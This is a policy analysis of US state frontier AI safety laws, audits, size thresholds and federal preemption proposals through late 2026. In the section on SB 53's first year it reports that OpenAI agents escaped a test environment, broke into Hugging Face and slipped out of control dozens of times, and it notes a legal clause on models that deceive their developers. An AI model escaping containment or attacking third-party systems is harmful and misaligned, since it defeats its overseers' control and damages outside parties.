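
Fiefia will join the Senate in January 2027, but in late November Broadband Breakfast still listed a new frontier bill as an open question.

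### Whether these laws compete with SB 53

National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) describes two main tracks of state AI law, one on the safety of frontier models and the other on particular uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado's new law fits neither, because it applies to many kinds of decision and covers both developers and the businesses that make the decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* notes that TRAIGA regulates uses of AI rather than the power of the models.

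The difference matters most for catastrophic risk. If a criminal used a frontier model to help make a biological weapon, the developer would probably not have violated TRAIGA unless it had intentionally aimed to encourage such crimes. Texas also wouldn't require the developer to publish a safety framework or report the incident.

These laws therefore don't conflict legally with SB 53. TRAIGA overrides local AI rules but doesn't stop the Texas legislature from adding a frontier law. Illinois had already restricted discriminatory uses of AI in hiring when it passed SB 315. Utah's bill is better evidence, because Fiefia proposed giving the state's existing AI office a new job instead of replacing it.

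Lighter AI laws and frontier laws could still compete for legislators' attention. A Texas legislator who doesn't want a frontier law can say that the state has already regulated AI, and most voters won't know the difference. A trade group could also offer TRAIGA to other Republican states as the sensible alternative to California's approach, as lobbyists did with Virginia's privacy law. But the comparison with privacy has limits. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* argues that Texas and Colorado differ much more on AI than Virginia and Colorado did on privacy. Companies could treat the two privacy laws as variations on one text, whereas complying with TRAIGA barely prepares a developer for SB 53.

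Colorado's experience is more worrying for supporters of frontier laws, because it shows that a state can undo a pioneering law before anyone has to follow it. Colorado left more than 20 months between signing and the first effective date, which gave opponents two regular sessions and a special one to seek changes. California left three months. By this measure, the Illinois audit is the provision most at risk of being undone, since it doesn't begin until 2028.

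Colorado's law also affected far more companies than the frontier laws do. It reached banks, insurers, employers and schools, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies. The frontier laws reach a few developers, and the best known of these developers have supported at least one of the laws.

### Copies and party lines

No other state enacted Colorado's 2024 approach, and Colorado's own requirements never took effect. Connecticut's version failed in 2024, and Texas abandoned its draft. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

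The sandbox has spread further. Texas created one a year after Utah, Delaware's legislature called for one for AI agents in 2025, and ALEC offers a model bill much like Utah's. Sandboxes are easy to copy because they cost little and joining is voluntary. TRAIGA's ban on intentional discrimination may be less attractive, since existing civil rights law already forbids most of what it covers. Other legislatures have also had little time to copy it.

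Political scientists disagree about how partisan AI legislation has become. Parinandi and colleagues found that votes on AI bills grew more partisan between 2018 and 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and a study of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support in both parties at first, but that support narrowed as lobbying became more organised and bills proposed stricter rules. Fewer than 2% of contacted legislators replied, so the survey could easily have missed those with little interest in AI.

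They argue that a new issue has no fixed place in politics, so its supporters can attach it to whichever established field suits them, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping". The same AI rules may attract both parties if presented as insurance regulation but divide them if presented as civil rights policy. Colorado presented its law as a measure against discrimination, and the Justice Department attacked it as "woke DEI ideology". SB 53 is about disasters such as biological weapons attacks, which both parties want to prevent.

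That may help a frontier bill in a Republican legislature, but Fiefia's bill still failed. The votes on these laws don't follow party lines neatly. A Republican wrote the Texas draft that copied Colorado's law, and Democrats led Colorado's retreat. Texas's Republican legislature can consider its own frontier law in January 2027, when it meets for its first regular session since passing TRAIGA.

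## Whether the frontier AI laws are getting stronger

Colorado cut back its AI law before any company had to follow it. The frontier AI laws, by contrast, have mostly become stronger since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, though not in every respect. A law becomes stronger if it covers more companies, asks more of them, requires someone to check their work or increases the penalties for violations. Officials also have to enforce it, so enforcement should be assessed separately.

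| Scale | SB 53 as signed | Changes by late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds in New York and Illinois | No change in the text |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, plus a disclosure statement | Stricter |
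| Who checks | The attorney general, after the event | Yearly audits in Illinois, a rule-writing office in New York, optional verifiers in California | Stricter, but only from 2027 or later |
| What a breach costs | Up to $1 million | Up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | Stricter |
| Enforcement | None before 2026 | A California lawsuit against OpenAI, apparently under older laws | Too early to tell |

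### What Illinois's auditors will check

The yearly audit is the largest addition Illinois made to California's text. Under SB 53, officials learn of a breach only from the press, a whistleblower or their own suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The audit fills this gap, so Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to verification.

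Audit requirements in SB 1047 and an early RAISE draft did not become law. WTOP reports that New York still requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, but the amended RAISE Act contains no such requirement, and Latham & Watkins finds nothing comparable in California or New York.

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. Under the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have relevant experience, including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and it can choose a more agreeable one the next year.

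The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", covering any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

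Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test each model before release, and the company releases a model three weeks before the tests finish. The auditor should report that as a deviation, and the attorney general could use the report in a lawsuit. If the framework had promised only to "consult outside experts", the auditor would probably find nothing wrong. Scott Wisor has called for outsiders to judge the models themselves because of this weakness.

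An auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident. The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and truthful statements, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. The auditor does get a partial view, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. Reporting is also the duty that outsiders are least able to check.

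Amendments to the bill did not settle TechNet's objection about standards. They specified who could conduct an audit and, as Shaw Local reported, moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. MultiState calculates that the new deadline leaves about a year and a half to train auditors and develop methods. On 20 May, TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, still told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

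The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the audits were meant to ensure compliance. This answers part of the objection, because checking a company against its own promises takes less judgement than deciding whether its model is safe. But the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a name that usually refers to standards accountants wrote for financial statements. Auditors in 2028 will have to work out for themselves how to apply those standards to a test of whether a model can help make a weapon.

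The start-ups' complaint about cost is weak as long as the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network also worried about who might fall under the law later, which depends on how well the thresholds still fit as the industry changes.

### California's registry and its optional verifiers

Newsom signed two bills on outside checks on 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois acted. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

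SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of an AI system, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A recognised organisation reports on its methods and funding each year, starting no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it.

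The last section of SB 813 says that the law does not require anyone who develops or uses AI to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. If a developer does have an audit and someone later sues over harm from the model, the audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

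An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and a higher one for emerging best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final bill has no commission and leaves the standards to the agency and its working groups.

AB 1405 imposes duties on auditors, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must sign their reports and avoid conflicts of interest, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

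This bill also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier draft would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records an estimate that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The committee held the bill that August, and it passed a year later. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. TechNet raised a similar objection in Illinois.

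| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, yearly | No | No |
| Who has duties | Large frontier developers | The state agency, and auditors that apply for recognition | Anyone selling covered AI audits |
| Key date | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registration from January 2029 |

Illinois has created demand for AI safety audits and California is creating rules for the auditors, but the first Illinois audits can begin a year before California's registry has to open. SB 813 may matter most by making compulsory assessments easier to introduce later, because the criteria and the recognised organisations would already exist.

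### Duties that keep failing

The changes that passed require developers to disclose more, disclose it sooner, or let someone check whether they did what they said. Proposals to limit what developers may do have failed, including the bans on risky releases in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. SB 1047's shutdown requirement has not returned. The Utah and Illinois bills that would have added child protection plans also failed.

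Weakened provisions can also spread from state to state. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects. The law covers people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who helps train a model and notices something alarming may not qualify. Illinois copied that definition, although its general Whistleblower Act still protects other employees.

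### How fixed thresholds change a law's reach

The thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue haven't changed, but AI companies have grown. Suppose a company earns $150 million this year and its revenue grows by 50% a year. In three years it will earn about $506 million, and if it has trained a frontier model, the framework and audit duties will apply to it the year after, even if no legislature votes to extend the law. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. The number of developers will be smaller, since one company can train several models.

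More efficient training works in the opposite direction. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2027 could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, or 2.5 × 10²⁵. The second model would be just as capable of helping someone make a weapon, but its developer would have no duties under any of the three laws, however large its revenue, unless it had also trained a model above the threshold.

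The laws could therefore cover more companies each year but a smaller share of the dangerous models. New York's first bill partly addressed this with a clause on cheaper models trained to imitate a frontier model, but Hochul's rewrite removed it. The revenue test also leaves out any well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model and no products to sell. Such a laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it doesn't have to publish a framework.

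Kudon's worry about start-ups that build on other companies' models depends on how the definition is read. It counts the original training run as well as any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a start-up that makes small changes to an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would count as a frontier developer, while on a narrow reading only computation that the start-up itself used would count. Even on the broad reading, the start-up would have light duties, mainly a short transparency report for each model and incident reports, until its revenue passed $500 million.

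Officials can propose new thresholds. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, and the Illinois emergency agency can recommend changes in a yearly report that begins by 2029. Legislators would still have to vote on any change, and a lower threshold would cover companies that have so far had no reason to lobby against these laws.

### SB 53's first year

The most visible result of SB 53 is the published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both issued one, and anyone can compare them. Much less is known about incidents, because the reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential and the state's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027.

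Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, conclude that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. They also note that early decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, will shape the law for years, so it can become stronger or weaker without being amended. Some of them have since joined organizations with a stake in those decisions, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

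The first big test came from outside the statute. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, issued a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

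News reports describe two legal grounds, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, and don't mention a claim under SB 53. The statute's definitions may help explain why. SB 53 addresses attacks by a model without human oversight, but an attack counts as catastrophic only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. That leaves the clause on models that deceive their developer, which requires proof that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Bonta could perhaps have argued instead that OpenAI departed from its own framework.

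The older laws also offer a broader remedy. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum for a single breach. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion.

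The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The attorney general would probably have had less to ask for if the incident reports under SB 53 had given the state the information it needed.

Interest in enforcement extends beyond the three states with frontier AI laws. Fifteen states were demanding answers from OpenAI about the breach (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026)). Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law, and its attorney general, Dave Sunday, is a Republican. Bonta was already preparing for such cases in 2025, when he said he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI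 With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025)).

After the attack, OpenAI asked for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach a third party's systems. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development. In 2024 the company had opposed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for more than their own promises. The new proposal would cover much of what went wrong in July, whether or not anyone was hurt. After months of repairs to its safeguards, OpenAI could probably comply sooner than a competitor that had not yet had such an incident.

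### Ceiling or ratchet

Some people expect the common text to become an upper limit on what states require. Once companies, law firms and legislators treat three similar laws as a national standard, any state that wants to add something has to explain why it is departing from that standard. Kudon used this argument against the Illinois audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes the laws as an emerging patchwork, although most of the text is the same.

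The opposing view is that the common text makes the laws stronger as they spread. A legislature that can copy 90% of a bill has time to debate the rest, and each state adds a duty that the next one can copy. New York added the 72-hour deadline and the $3 million penalty. Illinois kept both and added the audit.

The record since 2025 suggests that frontier AI laws are getting stronger on deadlines, penalties and checks on compliance. Kudon's argument also failed in the Illinois House, which passed the audit requirement without a vote against it. But this pattern rests on only three laws and has exceptions. Illinois did not adopt New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail", or California's rule that a whistleblower who wins can recover legal fees.

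The ceiling argument better explains what has stayed the same. The thresholds, the definition of catastrophe and the ten topics in a framework are identical in all three states, and developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. New York tried to change that last point, but Hochul cited California's text as her reason for pulling it back. Renewable energy targets rose most reliably where a local industry gained from higher targets, and apart from a small group of auditors, frontier AI does not yet have an industry that would gain from stricter rules.

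Uniformity can also favour the stricter text. If California's legislature adopted OpenAI's proposal in 2027 and required developers to monitor models during testing, the laws in New York and Illinois would no longer match California's. Anyone who had argued that the states should match would then have a reason to support a stricter rule in New York and Illinois.

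## How federal action can cut off, freeze or raise state rules

States can keep tightening their frontier AI laws only if federal law allows it. Since mid-2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several ways to limit states' power to do so, but by December 2026 none had overridden a state frontier AI law. The most detailed attempt, the FRONTIER Act, would impose stricter duties than any of the three states do. Whether states could still add their own duties depends largely on one clause, which one of the bill's two lead sponsors began rewriting in November.

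### The moratorium, the order, the framework and the statement

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the 2025 budget bill, without offering federal rules in exchange. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes the moratorium as a funding condition under which states that enforced AI rules would have lost federal money. Congress can legally set such conditions, as it did when it tied highway money to the drinking age. On 1 July 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

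On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose the part of their share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme that doesn't pay for building networks.

The task force can only sue, so a state law stands unless a judge strikes it down. The funding condition is legally doubtful because Congress created the broadband programme and a president can't add conditions the statute doesn't allow. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

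The administration's opposition has worked better as a threat, though mainly in a state run by the president's party. Utah's frontier bill died after a White House letter, while New York finished rewriting its law and Illinois passed one within seven months of the order.

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework, a request to Congress with no legal force. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the framework asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, along with their zoning rules and the rules for their own use of AI. The framework proposed a national standard but opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

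On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a court finds a conflict between state and federal law even though Congress never said it was overriding state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and judges don't have to agree with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

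Colorado had replaced the law seven weeks before the FTC voted. The theory also doesn't fit SB 53 well, since no federal rule requires developers to keep their safety practices secret.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text made no distinction between federalizing and preempting. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the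 basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

The sponsors then split it into 11 bills. They introduced the one on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers in three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
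| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with a report at least every six months |

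The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from the states. Its audit clause closely follows Illinois's, including the requirement to keep each report for as long as a model is "deployed, plus 5 years".

The federal bill's financial thresholds would cover a different set of companies from the state laws. A laboratory that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under the state laws, which require $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $300 million in AI spending would be a large developer in all three states but not under the federal bill. The Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it couldn't extend the law to cheaper models that proved just as dangerous.

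The bill is stricter than any of the state laws in several other ways. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Ignoring a duty for 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

The licensed verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which an Illinois auditor doesn't do. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, then for renewable 90-day periods. No state has enacted anything similar.

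The bill has no whistleblower provisions, an omission that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticises in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

### What Section 9 would take from the states

Under Section 9(b), no state may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names all three laws as targets of the clause.

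The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. It might mean obligations that go beyond the federal act, or obligations that a state adopts after Congress acts. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive because it is already in force. The ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them supports the first reading, as does the summary from Trahan's office, but California could still argue for the second.

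The timing is a larger problem because Section 9 takes effect immediately, while the federal duties come in gradually. If the president had signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer have enforced SB 53's framework duty from that day, but developers would have had until March 2028 to publish a federal framework. The Commerce Department would have had until late August 2027 to set up a way of receiving incident reports. Most large developers would probably have left their existing frameworks online, but no attorney general could have sued them for departing from those frameworks. Section 9 also has no end date, although press reports still often mention the three-year limit in the June draft.

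The clause also protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even if the model is below the 10²⁶-operation threshold for the federal duties. If a model below the threshold were dangerous, the FRONTIER Act would not require its developer to publish anything, and no state could require it to do so.

Under four savings clauses, states could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI should fall under the first clause, because it appears to rest on general laws rather than SB 53. California's new rules for AI auditors would probably survive too, since they put duties on auditors rather than developers.

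Section 9(b) covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, but not rules about what a model may do or when a company may release it, so it is narrower than its critics sometimes imply. Read literally, it would override existing state disclosure laws but leave states free to enact the kind of release ban that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. Companies would argue that the federal emergency powers leave no room for such a ban, and a court might agree.

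### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces this ceiling with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The table compares the two versions, assuming the federal duties stay as they were in July.

| State rule | Section 9(b) in July | Floor version |
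|---|---|---|
| SB 53's published framework | Falls | Stands only where it asks for more than the federal rules |
| SB 53's 15-day incident deadline | Falls | Falls, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Mostly stand | Stand |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Falls | Stands where it checks more than the federal audit |
| A 2027 bill requiring all incident reports within 24 hours | Falls | Stands |
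| A 2027 bill banning unreasonably risky releases | Probably stands | Stands |

The Illinois audit shows how a federal floor might work. The federal auditor would check only whether a company followed its own framework, while an Illinois auditor must also check its other disclosures. One firm could do both audits in a single visit, so keeping the state's audit would add fairly little cost.

SB 53 is harder to classify because its deadline is weaker than the federal one, but its whistleblower rules protect people the federal bill does not cover. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, as they do under federal medical privacy rules, California would lose the deadline and keep the rest. If they compared the laws as wholes, SB 53 might survive or be preempted as a unit. Trahan's outline would need to specify who makes this comparison, since a Commerce Department opposed to state rules could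 decide that very few of them are more protective.

Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah in 2027, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The July clause would void the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports but probably leave its requirement for child protection plans. Under a federal floor, the 15-day reporting deadline in his 2026 bill would matter only if he made it stricter than the federal act's.

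California and New York let officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their incident-reporting rules, and Illinois lets them do so for its whole act. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline and yearly audit would probably qualify. But state officials would have to approve the substitution, and they might hesitate to give up reports that come directly to them. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce the act.

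### Congress after the midterms

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. But at the start of December, Trahan was still reworking the bill. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

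Because of the midterm elections, Democrats will be able from January to pass a floor through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they will have 56 seats and would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. They would also need Trump's signature, because they don't have the votes to override a veto. Republicans can't pass a ceiling without Democratic votes. The most likely result in 2027 is no federal law, unless another incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack pushes the parties to compromise.

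The rewrite may also reduce companies' support for the bill. OpenAI asked Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks, but a federal floor would impose federal duties on it without overriding stricter state laws. If OpenAI cares most about uniform rules, it may prefer three similar state laws to one federal law plus whatever each state adds.

States may move faster than Congress, as Lau and colleagues suggest. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and all three frontier AI laws so far have come from states under full Democratic control.

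### The patchwork argument

The industry's case for preemption is that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has said that the states are going in 50 directions and cited about 1,200 AI bills. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist attributes to faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much he thinks state laws slow adoption.

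CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example at a conference on 1 December. Some states require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. A small company caught between two such laws might leave one of the states. This is a real conflict, and it could arise with chatbots too.

Most AI bills never become law, and most that pass don't regulate companies. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, examined 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025. Only 33 (12%), from 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. The rest did things like fund university courses, set up study committees or punish people who make deepfakes.

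The count of 33 depends on which laws are included. The memo also lists 24 laws on high-risk decisions, 19 on transparency and 10 on chatbots, and it doesn't explain how these overlap with the 33. Even a few laws can burden companies heavily, because a single California law may affect a company's practice everywhere. Hayden objects to preemption broad enough to cancel existing state laws, such as those on social media, but not to all preemption.

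The patchwork argument is weak for the frontier laws because their texts are so alike and nobody has identified a case where obeying one means breaking another. It would be stronger if a fourth state defined a frontier model differently, or if two states required incompatible tests. Even then, it would support a single federal rule of any strictness, including one as strict as the toughest state's.

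### How often state policies become federal law

Supporters of state laws often hope that Congress will eventually copy them. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) covers 170 policies that began in the states, of which 81 (48%) became national. That count includes policies adopted through court decisions and presidential orders as well as acts of Congress, so same-sex marriage is on the list.

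They then tested whether the early adopters' traits could predict which policies would become national. They gave two statistical models 40 facts about each policy, including its subject, its era, and whether the first states to adopt it were rich, urban, liberal or known for innovation. Guessing that no policy would become national would have been right 52.3% of the time. The better model was right 57.3% of the time, or eight or nine more correct answers out of 170. A model that used only the five most informative facts did slightly worse than that guess.

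The study lists California, New York, Texas, Massachusetts and Illinois as well-known innovators, and three of the five have passed frontier AI laws. In the study's data, such states started about as many policies that stalled as policies that became national, so their adoption isn't a clear sign that frontier laws will spread.

The number of states needed for a policy to become national also varied, averaging about 25 but spread almost evenly from one to 49. If the spread had been exactly even, about 6% of the successful policies would have become national with three states or fewer, which is about 3% of all 170 policies. That figure is only a rough guide, because the data probably favour policies that spread well, since researchers seldom record an idea that stopped in its first state. Also, few of the policies concerned an industry that was asking Congress for a national rule.

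Connor and Clauset had more success forecasting dates by fitting an S-shaped curve to the pace of early adoptions. For same-sex marriage, a forecast from the first ten states made 2015 the single most likely year, and the Supreme Court acted that year. Their forecasts for the future have done less well. In 2018 they put the median date for national legalisation of recreational marijuana at 2023, but it didn't happen by then. A median leaves half of the probability for later years, so one miss doesn't refute the method, but it does show that an early curve reveals little about when the federal government will act. Frontier AI has only three adoptions to fit, fewer than the five used in the study's shortest test.

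The three states are similar, so even those adoptions show only that one kind of state will pass such a law. The study also can't show whether federal action would help or hinder the states. The FRONTIER Act would count as a success in its data with either version of Section 9, although the July version would end most state lawmaking on the subject and the November version would let it continue.

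The early adopters have had a clearer influence on the wording. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill 17 days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, and the bill uses the states' figures of 10²⁶ operations, more than 50 casualties and more than $1 billion in damage. If the three states had written different laws, Congress would have had to choose among them or start again.
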